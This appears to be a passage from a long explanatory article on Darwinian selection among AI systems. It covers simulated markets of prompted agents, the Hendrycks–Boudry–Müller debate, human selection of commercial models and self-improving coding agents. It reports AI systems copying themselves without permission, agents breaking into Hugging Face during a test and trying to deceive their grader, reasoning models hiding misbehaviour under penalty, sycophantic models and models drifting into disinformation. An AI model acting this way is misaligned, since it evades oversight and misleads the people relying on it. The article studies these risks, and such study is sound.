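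| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the best. In the public-goods game, a contribution of one unit doubles in value and is then split equally, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, which other users then copy because they earn so much. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is why cooperation survived better in groups of four.

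Their agents were anonymous and could not communicate. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) are also self-interested, but they can gossip publicly about how others behaved in a donation game. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation but relies on social reasoning the model had already acquired in training. As in Tierra, much of the outcome depends on what the designers put into the ancestor.

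### The simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite the agents' instructions but added a control to measure the model's bias. They also told the agents nothing about the competition. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

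All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The team began with a short prompt introducing an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and had the model write 20 variations of it. The team told the model to change the prompt but did not mention accuracy, cost or a market. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds and received no feedback on whether an answer was right.

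Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fine but was charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. The software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. It then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt to create a replacement.

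Both markets were harsh at first. In the market with fines for errors, an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a newcomer. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens an answer, but the initial average was 309.

The third condition had no payments or bankruptcies. The software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Prompts still varied and were inherited, but success had no effect on which ones spread. The team ran each condition ten times.

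| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The evolved prompts are readable and differ as expected. Agents fined for errors had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while agents charged for tokens had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

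#### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market, even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because this model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Biologists call characteristics like accuracy and token use correlated traits, meaning that they change together under selection because they share an underlying cause. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between the two was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and the task rather than from the markets.

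Suppose half the agents write out their working, use 450 tokens and are right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half answer at once, use 100 tokens and are right 10 per cent of the time. If a penalty on token use lets the quick agents leave three times as many copies, their share of the population rises from half to three-quarters. Average token use falls from 275 to 188, and average accuracy from 50 to 30 per cent. If the agents had a calculator, short answers could be just as accurate, and the same penalty might not reduce accuracy.

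Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. Their agents had no reward to pursue and could not have known that short answers gave them an advantage. They also contrast it with a 2026 bidding experiment by Zonghao Ying and others, whose agents became deceptive by reflecting on their results and rewriting their own instructions. In the arithmetic markets, each agent kept the same prompt for life and only the mix of agents changed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looks for a similar side effect in the training of a single model, using the Price equation to track traits that the reward did not target.

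#### Selection or biased rewriting

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, but with only ten runs, this result is weak evidence that there was no bias. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and elaborate prompts encourage longer, more accurate answers.

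Accuracy rose 57 points to 94 per cent when errors were fined, and reached 67 per cent in the neutral condition. If rewriting had the same effect in every condition, selection would account for only the 27-point difference. This probably understates selection's effect, because the market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round while the neutral condition replaced two, so the neutral condition's prompts went through many more rewrites. In the token market, selection seems to have worked against rewriting's bias towards accuracy. Accuracy there fell 27 points from its starting level and ended 57 points below the neutral level.

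The team attributes three of the four changes to selection, but not the increase in token use where errors were fined, because the final figure of 443 was not significantly higher than the neutral condition's 383.

The number of surviving founding lineages should also be compared with the neutral condition, where about two-thirds disappeared by chance. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition, but in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The market that fined errors ended with slightly fewer lineages than the neutral condition, despite far fewer replacements. Each new prompt had a single parent, so lineages could not merge or borrow from one another.

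### What the experimenters supplied

The experiments differ most in what does the copying.

| Experiment | What descendants inherit | Source of variation | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A program that copies itself | Random errors | Speed of copying, and the reaper |
| Vallinder and Hughes | A written strategy | A model modifying survivors' advice | The richer half of each generation survives |
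| Willis and colleagues | A choice of model and attitude | Random replacement | Simulated users copy those who earn more |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A system prompt | A model rewriting a parent's prompt | Bankruptcy, and copying from the five most profitable |

Of these four, only Tierra had programs that copied themselves. In the arithmetic markets, no agent could copy itself, resist removal or take anything from another. Each earned 100 units per answer regardless of how well the others did, so the agents competed only for the 20 places the researchers had set. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". They adjusted the mutation instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. They used one model and one kind of task, and a different task might have produced a weaker response or none.

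Their central result depends less on those details. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about what the market paid for, yet the population adapted to it within 25 rounds. The agents had no bad intentions, so checking each one for them would not have predicted the fall in accuracy. Predicting it would have required examining the payment rule, the copying rule and the agents' correlated traits together. Ray's parasites arose similarly, by exploiting his decision to let programs run one another's instructions.

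The change would also have been easy to stop because the copying was controlled. If a customer had checked the answers and refused to pay for wrong ones, careless agents would have lost their advantage, and Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse wherever clients verify the work. The underlying model never changed, so restoring the original prompt would have restored the original behaviour. A biological population that has lost a gene variant cannot recover it so easily. How far this applies to commercial AI depends on who copies and discards agents there, and on what grounds.

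## Commercial AI models under human and market selection

In the arithmetic markets, a few researchers decided what counted as success and which prompts to copy. Nobody has that much control over commercial AI. Companies train models, customers choose among them, and hobbyists modify those that developers publish. Each of these decisions affects which models have descendants. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed about whether this process is more like breeding dogs and wheat or more like evolution in the wild.

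### What leaves descendants

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly or fine-tune them, which means training the model further for a particular purpose. Weights are one of several things in commercial AI that people copy, change and discard.

| What people copy | How it leaves descendants | What helps it spread |
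|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying the file, or training it further | Developers' plans, downloads, running cost |
| Prompts | Reuse in other agents | Good results for whoever wrote them |
| Product lines | New versions under the same name | Sales |
| Companies | Growth, or new firms that former staff start | Profit and investment |
| Design ideas | Imitation by other developers | Results that others can reproduce |

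The lineages of a company and its product can have opposite fates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. In 2022 Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer and turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft survived, but its competitor's technology displaced its old browser design. We would see this displacement by counting browser designs but not by counting companies.

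A model's popularity is different from its fitness. A model can answer millions of questions a day and still have no direct descendants if its developer trains the next one from scratch. Hendrycks still counts the next model as inheriting from it if the developer reuses the architecture, data or training environment. By that standard, nearly every model has many ancestors, including some from rival companies.

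### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best record of descent among models comes from Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and usually say which one they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of these models and linked fine-tuned models to their parents. Some families were far larger than others. Models also inherit traits, since those in the same family were more alike than unrelated models in traits such as licence, language and the wording of their descriptions.

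Sibling models tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent. In asexual organisms, random mutation makes siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose each child has a 10 per cent chance of changing a given trait, and no two children change it in the same way. A child then matches its parent 90 per cent of the time, but two siblings match only when neither has changed, which happens 81 per cent of the time. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child when many children change in the same way. If a parent model works in many languages and 80 per cent of those who fine-tune it make an English-only version, a child matches its parent only 20 per cent of the time, while two siblings match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

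Laufer and his co-authors found several such trends. Multilingual models gave rise to English-only ones. Restrictive commercial licences gave way to more permissive ones, often in breach of the parent model's licence. Model descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates.

None of these trends requires selection. If every model had one descendant, people's fine-tuning habits would still move the average, and the whole change would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation. It would be evidence of selection if English-only models had more descendants than multilingual ones because of their language. Unequal family sizes alone do not show this, since a famous developer's model may attract imitators whatever its traits. The study also depends on what publishers chose to disclose, and it cannot trace the private ancestry of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

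### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and individuals want different things, so there will be many different agents. Developers build on earlier systems, so each generation will resemble the last. Some agents will be cheaper or more capable than others, so they will spread further.

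Hendrycks argues that selection usually produces selfishness, which he defines as egoistic or nepotistic behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour does not require bad intentions. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, and a lion that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own. By the same definition, Hendrycks considers it often selfish for an AI to take over someone's job.

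In his scenario, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it earns more and competitors copy it. People gradually stop checking the agents' work, and the agents take over developing their successors.

Extra options help an agent only if they are profitable. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $100 and the fine is $1,000. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, an agent that takes the shortcut gains $50 on average and will tend to spread. If the chance is 15 per cent, it loses $50 on average. Enforcement can therefore make the shortcut a disadvantage, and Hendrycks includes regulation among his remedies. But the chance of being caught depends partly on the agent, so enforcement would also favour agents that hide their offences better.

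If selfishness is defined broadly as behaviour that increases propagation, it is almost true by definition that selection favours it. An assistant that people copy because it gives good advice would also fit this definition, apart from the words "often at the expense of others". The definition does not establish whether selection will favour deception and the pursuit of power, which depends on what people reward.

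The claim that selection favours AIs over humans requires more than AIs replacing human workers. When a company replaces a clerk with an AI, this affects how many children the clerk has only if losing the income does. The same is true when ordinary people lose jobs to genetically enhanced people.

### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that dangerous selfishness follows. Competition to reproduce can favour docility if that is what the breeder wants. Human Progress defines domestication as human control over an animal's reproduction, and feral animals as those that have escaped it. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because many choose their own mates. Dogs that attack people usually die or do not get to breed.

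Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not say where an AI lineage's mutations would come from. Most computer viruses multiply without mutation, so they are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. If nearly all changes to AI systems come from engineers, they control both the variation available to selection and which variants survive.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that fierce competition between companies amounts to blind selection, and consider aviation and nuclear power as comparisons. Competition can reward safety when customers can see an accident and know whose fault it was, as when passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. Customers would find it much harder to notice an AI that gave slightly worse advice to keep them talking.

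Selecting for one trait can also bring unwanted ones. Breeding bulldogs for flat faces gave them breathing problems, much as charging for tokens reduced accuracy in the simulated market. Domestication therefore makes AI less likely to want to dominate people, but it protects less well against harmful traits that accompany useful ones.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is conditional, since they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if highly capable AIs went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

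### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In their breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection comes from the open environment. They warn that current trends could lead from the first to the second. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, reports that they recommend humans keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction.

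They reject domestication as a source of comfort. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their main objections and answers each.

AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could undermine their control, whereas farmers select animals for fur or milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This shows that skill alone does not make a program try to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use the internet, because a chess program never has to act outside the game.

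Another objection is that nobody is in charge. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that this resembles farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for their own purposes. Such varied aims make it less likely that every lineage will become dominant or selfish. But having many breeders also raises the chance that one loses control. If 10,000 developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing an agent that spread by itself in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 63 per cent.

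Müller and his colleagues also point out that a company might select its model for docility, while platforms that use the model select for engagement and criminals select for the ability to attack. Boudry calls this breeding by people with bad aims and compares it to the design of addictive cigarettes. He is right that blind evolution is not needed to explain it, but the harm to victims is much the same under either classification.

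#### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which the journal published in July with a response from his opponents. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. They add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

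If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, acknowledges some risk in this but notes that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. He also thinks that the precautionary principle ignores the harm done by going without a technology, and cites deaths from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power.

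His argument about deception is less convincing. In biology, he says, deception helps spread the deceiver's genes, whereas a language model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. But he argued in the earlier essay that companies retrain models that appear deceptive, which selects against the trait. If so, a model's chance of surviving unchanged does depend on whether its developers notice its deception, and retraining may remove only the deception they notice.

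All the participants accept that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how soon this might happen and how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The comparison holds only while AI depends on people as a parasite depends on its host. An AI that could build and power its own computers would be a competitor, and one competitor can eliminate another. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove large animals to extinction this way in the last ice age.

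#### Whether selfishness is the problem

In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject a premise that Hendrycks and his critics had largely shared.

The simulated market gives the claim some support. Its agents became useless at arithmetic without pursuing any interest of their own or taking anything from one another. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result still resembles selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it, because the agents that spread were cheap to run and gave their customers nothing of value. On his definition, then, "selfish" describes the outcome but not its cause, which was a payment rule combined with a link between two traits.

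Cooperation can also be dangerous. Shulman thought that groups of uploads who were ready to die for one another might be more willing to attack outsiders. A regulator who looked only for selfish agents could miss this danger.

### What buyers reward

If humans are the breeders, the traits of future AI depend on what humans choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by having language models compete to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of other language models. The audience models chose between the versions, and El and Zou then trained the competing models on those choices.

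| Setting | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

Harmful content increased even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In the largest increase, disinformation nearly tripled, which could be a rise from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to 58. The simulated audience could not find out that a product did not work and refuse to buy it again, so the experiment resembles a market of first impressions more than one that depends on repeat customers.

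Real users also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In withdrawing the update, OpenAI acted like a breeder correcting a mistake. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but so many customers complained that it restored the old model for paying users, which shows that customers can bring back a model they like.

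Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is making models safer, since newer ones score better on tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour fits what people intend). Customers who use AI for important work have good reason to want reliable systems. But a higher score alone doesn't show that a model behaves better, because the model may only be better at recognising what the tests reward.

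Pilgrim and colleagues note that most AI systems in use put a price or a limit on tokens, and they expect this to favour models that write less. Customers can counteract that pressure by checking the models' work, but in some fields nobody can or does.

### Copying without permission

Market selection remains a form of breeding as long as people decide which systems to run. Müller and colleagues cite two experiments to show that this could change. By late 2026, AI systems could copy themselves under test conditions. In one experiment, they did so without explicit instructions. In the other, language models exploited weaknesses in other computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there.

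Sustaining a population is harder than making a copy. Each copy needs powerful hardware and must either pay for it or use it without the owner noticing. The population grows only if each copy makes more than one lasting copy on average before someone deletes it. With an average of 0.8, a hundred copies shrink to about 11 after ten rounds, while with an average of 1.2 they grow to about 619. The two experiments show that copying is possible, but not that the average would exceed one against defenders trying to stop it.

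If an AI made only exact copies of itself, their number could grow without any evolution. The copies would behave like an ordinary computer virus, and a defence that worked against one would work against all of them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are most worried about copies that differ. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they compare attempts to control evolving AI with the use of antibiotics, which promotes resistance unless it kills every bacterium. Suppose 1,000 copies are loose and 10 of them can evade a new defence. Under that defence, each ordinary copy leaves an average of 0.5 copies in the next round, while each evasive copy still leaves an average of 1.5 and passes the ability on. After ten rounds, about one ordinary copy and 577 evasive ones remain.

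Public reports of real incidents have not shown anything like this. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a capabilities test at OpenAI. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or deceiving the system that graded them. The agents were numerous and acted without permission, but Lo and Zhao do not describe successive generations in which altered copies outlasted others. Müller and his colleagues wrote shortly before the incident that the self-copying seen so far was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

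Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without something to measure. They want assessments to cover the whole system around a model. Natural candidates for measurement would be the average number of unauthorised copies each copy produces and the degree to which those copies inherit changes.

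An escaped AI would still start with the traits its developers had given it. One reader replied to Boudry that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors, and are more likely to lick a person than bite. How long an escaped AI stayed friendly would depend on whether friendliness still helped it reproduce.

### Human support as a reason to be useful

Lo and Zhao model a case in which helping people helps AI reproduce, so neither humans nor AI have to displace the other. In their model, an aligned AI instance (a running copy) uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses all of them to copy itself. A lineage can mix the two, and it passes its mix on to its descendants.

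General human prosperity does not give aligned lineages an advantage over self-directed ones. If AI makes people richer and they buy more computers, self-directed lineages can benefit without having contributed. Aligned lineages need a benefit that others do not receive, and Lo and Zhao suggest that this could be help after a failure. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop all of them, and people may prefer to restart lineages that have been useful.

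A simplified example shows how this works. In a normal year, self-directed instances double in number and aligned ones multiply by 1.5. One year in five, a failure stops every instance, and people restore 80 per cent of the aligned ones and 10 per cent of the others. If a fraction f of the lineage is aligned, its average growth factor per year over the long run is

(2 − 0.5f)^0.8 × (0.1 + 0.7f)^0.2

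An entirely self-directed lineage grows by a factor of 1.10 a year and an entirely aligned one by 1.32. The best mixture, with 69 per cent aligned, grows by 1.34. Alignment slows the lineage's growth in most years but protects it in bad ones.

The result changes when people judge badly or the AI needs them less.

| After a failure | Aligned instances restored | Self-directed instances restored | Aligned share that selection favours |
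|---|---|---|---|
| People restore mostly aligned instances | 80% | 10% | 69% |
| People cannot tell them apart | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 60% restart themselves, and people treat the rest as in the first row | 92% | 64% | 0% |

With these growth rates, selection favours some alignment only if aligned instances are restored more than twice as often as self-directed ones. Once a lineage can restart half of its instances by itself, even perfect human judgement cannot make selection favour alignment. Lo and Zhao derive two such thresholds in their general model, a minimum accuracy for human targeting and a maximum level of AI autonomy.

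Both conditions can fail over time. AI lineages may invest in their own means of recovery, or grow so numerous that limited human help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have an incentive to leave it to others. Even if selection favours some alignment, that may not be enough to prevent human decline. In the model, however, AI that cannot recover without people cannot drive them to extinction, because its numbers fall as theirs do.

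Stricter control does not always help, because heavy penalties may favour concealment over compliance when developers cannot fully distinguish good behaviour from its imitation. Lo and Zhao cite a case in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment imposed by control erodes after the control ends, unless people continue to reward aligned behaviour.

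The GPT-4o case suggests that people will find it difficult to target their help accurately. Customers had the model restored because they liked it, which may have little to do with whether it benefited them. A company that restarts its servers after a breakdown likewise restores whatever earns money. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection among humans can also change how carefully people target their help. Laws and customs can make people more or less careful much faster than natural selection can.

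### Humans and AI as parts of one evolutionary unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes another way in which neither people nor AI would displace the other. Several times in the history of life, organisms that once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger one. The mitochondria in human cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only inside cells. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could go through a similar transition. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, base the idea on people's growing dependence on AI.

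Selection could act on human–AI partnerships only if they differed, affected how many children people had, and passed from parents to children. Human genes are already inherited. Rainey points out that parents could pass on the AI through a simple custom of copying the algorithms from their own devices to those they give their children, so the technology would not have to reproduce itself.

This custom would tie the AI's success to the family's. Suppose families with one kind of assistant have 0.9 surviving children for every 1.0 in other families. If the assistant passes only from parent to child, it becomes rarer each generation. If the average family also persuades 0.2 outside families to adopt it, the number of families using it grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, even though it leaves them with fewer surviving children. Biologists see the same difference in parasites, which can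 harm a host more and still spread if they can move to another.

Commercial AI spreads mostly from companies to customers rather than from parents to children. A company sends the same update to millions of customers, whatever their parents used, and this removes most of the inherited differences on which selection between families would act. Such selection would be more likely to act on personal memories and settings that people kept for life and left to their children. Even then, companies would replace the underlying models many times within one human generation.

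Joining a larger unit would also mean losing some independence. Mitochondria have survived for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone. People who could have children only with an AI's help would still have descendants, but they would no longer fully control their reproduction.

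## AI systems that design their successors

Companies still decide which AI models to train, but AI systems now do part of the research behind them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic based the figure on ratings made by its own models, so it is not an independent measurement.

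An AI system that does AI research can influence how its successors differ from it. Parents who edit embryos would also direct their descendants' traits, but they would choose from a short list of known variants and wait decades to see the results in adults. A program can rewrite any part of another program's code and test the changes within hours.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove that most changes to a real AI system would help, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

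The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. Only the program evolves, while the language model stays the same. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks a parent agent. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts the tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. A run takes about two weeks, or about four hours per new agent on average.

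An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has three children gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 20 per cent and has none gets a weight of 20. The weaker agent is then twice as likely to be the next parent. The rule makes it harder for one successful family to dominate the archive, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of having descendants.

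The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on a benchmark called Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The evolved agents edited files more precisely, and some made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The improvements also carried over to other tests and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. When both agents ran on a newer language model, the original solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

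Zhang and colleagues also tested what each part of the system contributed. When the original agent designed all the successors, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better designers. Without the archive, each agent built on the latest one, and a single bad modification made later improvements harder. In the lineage that produced the best agent, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage at round 4.

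Selection operates on these agents even though parents design the variation, because the agents vary, inherit code and leave unequal numbers of descendants as a result of their scores. They compete for a limited number of rounds. People still control reproduction, because the agents cannot edit the rule that picks parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

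### Harris's tree of programs

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does well on programming tests will also be good at designing successors. In April 2026, Harris built a model that does not depend on this assumption, so it can show what happens when an AI is more or less successful than its successors.

A random mutation usually changes a genome slightly, and a later mutation can reverse it. An AI, however, might design a successor that has little in common with itself, and its descendants would be very unlikely to recreate the original program. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree, where each program branches to those it might design, with probabilities determined by its code. Fitness is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants, based on either a test or their own judgement. In this model, people control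 which programs have descendants but not how those descendants are designed.

A parent's design probabilities add up to 1, so they affect which descendants appear but not how many. The number depends only on fitness. If a lineage has Z(s) members after s generations, and their average fitness is f̄(s), then

Z(s + 1) = f̄(s) × Z(s)

A lineage that starts with one program therefore grows to the product of its average fitnesses so far. Its lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation:

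g = lim (s → ∞) [f̄(0) × f̄(1) × … × f̄(s − 1)]^(1/s)

The geometric mean of a lineage's average fitness across generations can differ from its immediate success. For example, suppose line A of a program has a fitness of 3 in the first generation and 1 in every later one, while line B has a fitness of 1 in the first generation and 2 in every later one.

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Size after 1 generation | 3 | 1 |
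| After 2 generations | 3 | 2 |
| After 3 generations | 3 | 4 |
| After 10 generations | 3 | 512 |
| Lineage exponent | 1 | 2 |

After one generation, line A is three times as large as line B. Line B is larger from the third generation, and by the tenth it makes up 99.4 per cent of the two lines combined. Line A's early success tripled its size once, which has no effect on its average growth over many generations.

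The exponent uses a geometric mean because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A line whose fitness alternates between 4 and 0.5 has an arithmetic mean fitness of 2.25, but it only doubles every two generations. After ten generations it has grown 32-fold, while a line with a constant fitness of 1.5 has grown 58-fold.

The exponent does not always determine which lineage prevails. In one of Harris's examples, a lineage with a constant fitness of 1 competes with a lineage whose fitness is slightly below 1 but keeps getting closer to it. Both have an exponent of 1, yet the second lineage's share shrinks towards zero. Some lineages have no single exponent, because their fitness changes after longer and longer periods and its running average never converges.

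#### Designs that close off the future

Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's. The ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces, so it must grow at least as fast as the descendant's in the long run.

One bad design can therefore permanently limit the fitness of a program's descendants. Harris gives the example of a program with a fitness of 1 and two possible successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Each later program also has one fitter and one less fit successor, but the size of the change halves every generation. Descendants of the fitter successor can approach a fitness of 2. Descendants of the other can never exceed 1, even if every later change is an improvement, and their share of the population falls towards zero.

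This result depends on the branches never rejoining. Harris acknowledges that his tree leaves out communication between AIs, merged code and the reuse of earlier systems. With any of these, a lineage that made a poor design choice could copy a better design from a rival. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes coding agents that already use evidence from several lineages when they modify themselves. Copying would let a successful design spread widely even if the lineage it came from died out, as happened with some Neanderthal genes.

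#### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and others described in 2025, uses a practical measure related to the lineage exponent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that Wang's team found a mismatch between agents' test performance and their capacity to improve themselves. Their system therefore rates an agent by the results of its whole clade, the agent and all its descendants.

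A clade's exponent depends on an unlimited future, so its past results are only a guide to it. In the example above, an observer who stopped after two generations would still have preferred line A. Comparing the scores of different systems is also misleading. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 78.3 per cent for the Mendel Gödel Machine, above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 per cent, but the Mendel Gödel Machine used a different language model and a different set of tasks.

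### Why fitness need not rise

AI systems that design their own successors need not keep getting fitter. Harris shows this with a tree in which each program has only one possible successor. If fitness halves in every generation, nothing in the model stops the decline, because there are no alternatives for selection to act on. Fisher's theorem does not prevent this, since it applies only when offspring match their parents.

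An AI could design a less fit successor by misjudging what people will pay for or by breaking something it meant to improve. A less fit successor could also lead to a better one, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage.

Harris finds that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces copies of itself. Harris calls this second condition η-locking.

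Suppose 100 programs each have a fitness of 2, the highest possible. A tenth of their offspring are locked copies, and the rest are redesigned programs whose fitness is 1 from then on.

| Generation | Locked copies | Redesigned programs | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 80 | 180 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 320 | 180 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 180 | 1.98 |

Average fitness falls from 2 to 1.1 in one generation because most redesigns are worse, then recovers as the locked copies multiply. If a redesign had been better than the original, its locked copies would have spread the same way. A bad design therefore cannot destroy what earlier ones achieved. Under these conditions, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so the guarantee depends on most programs no longer redesigning their successors.

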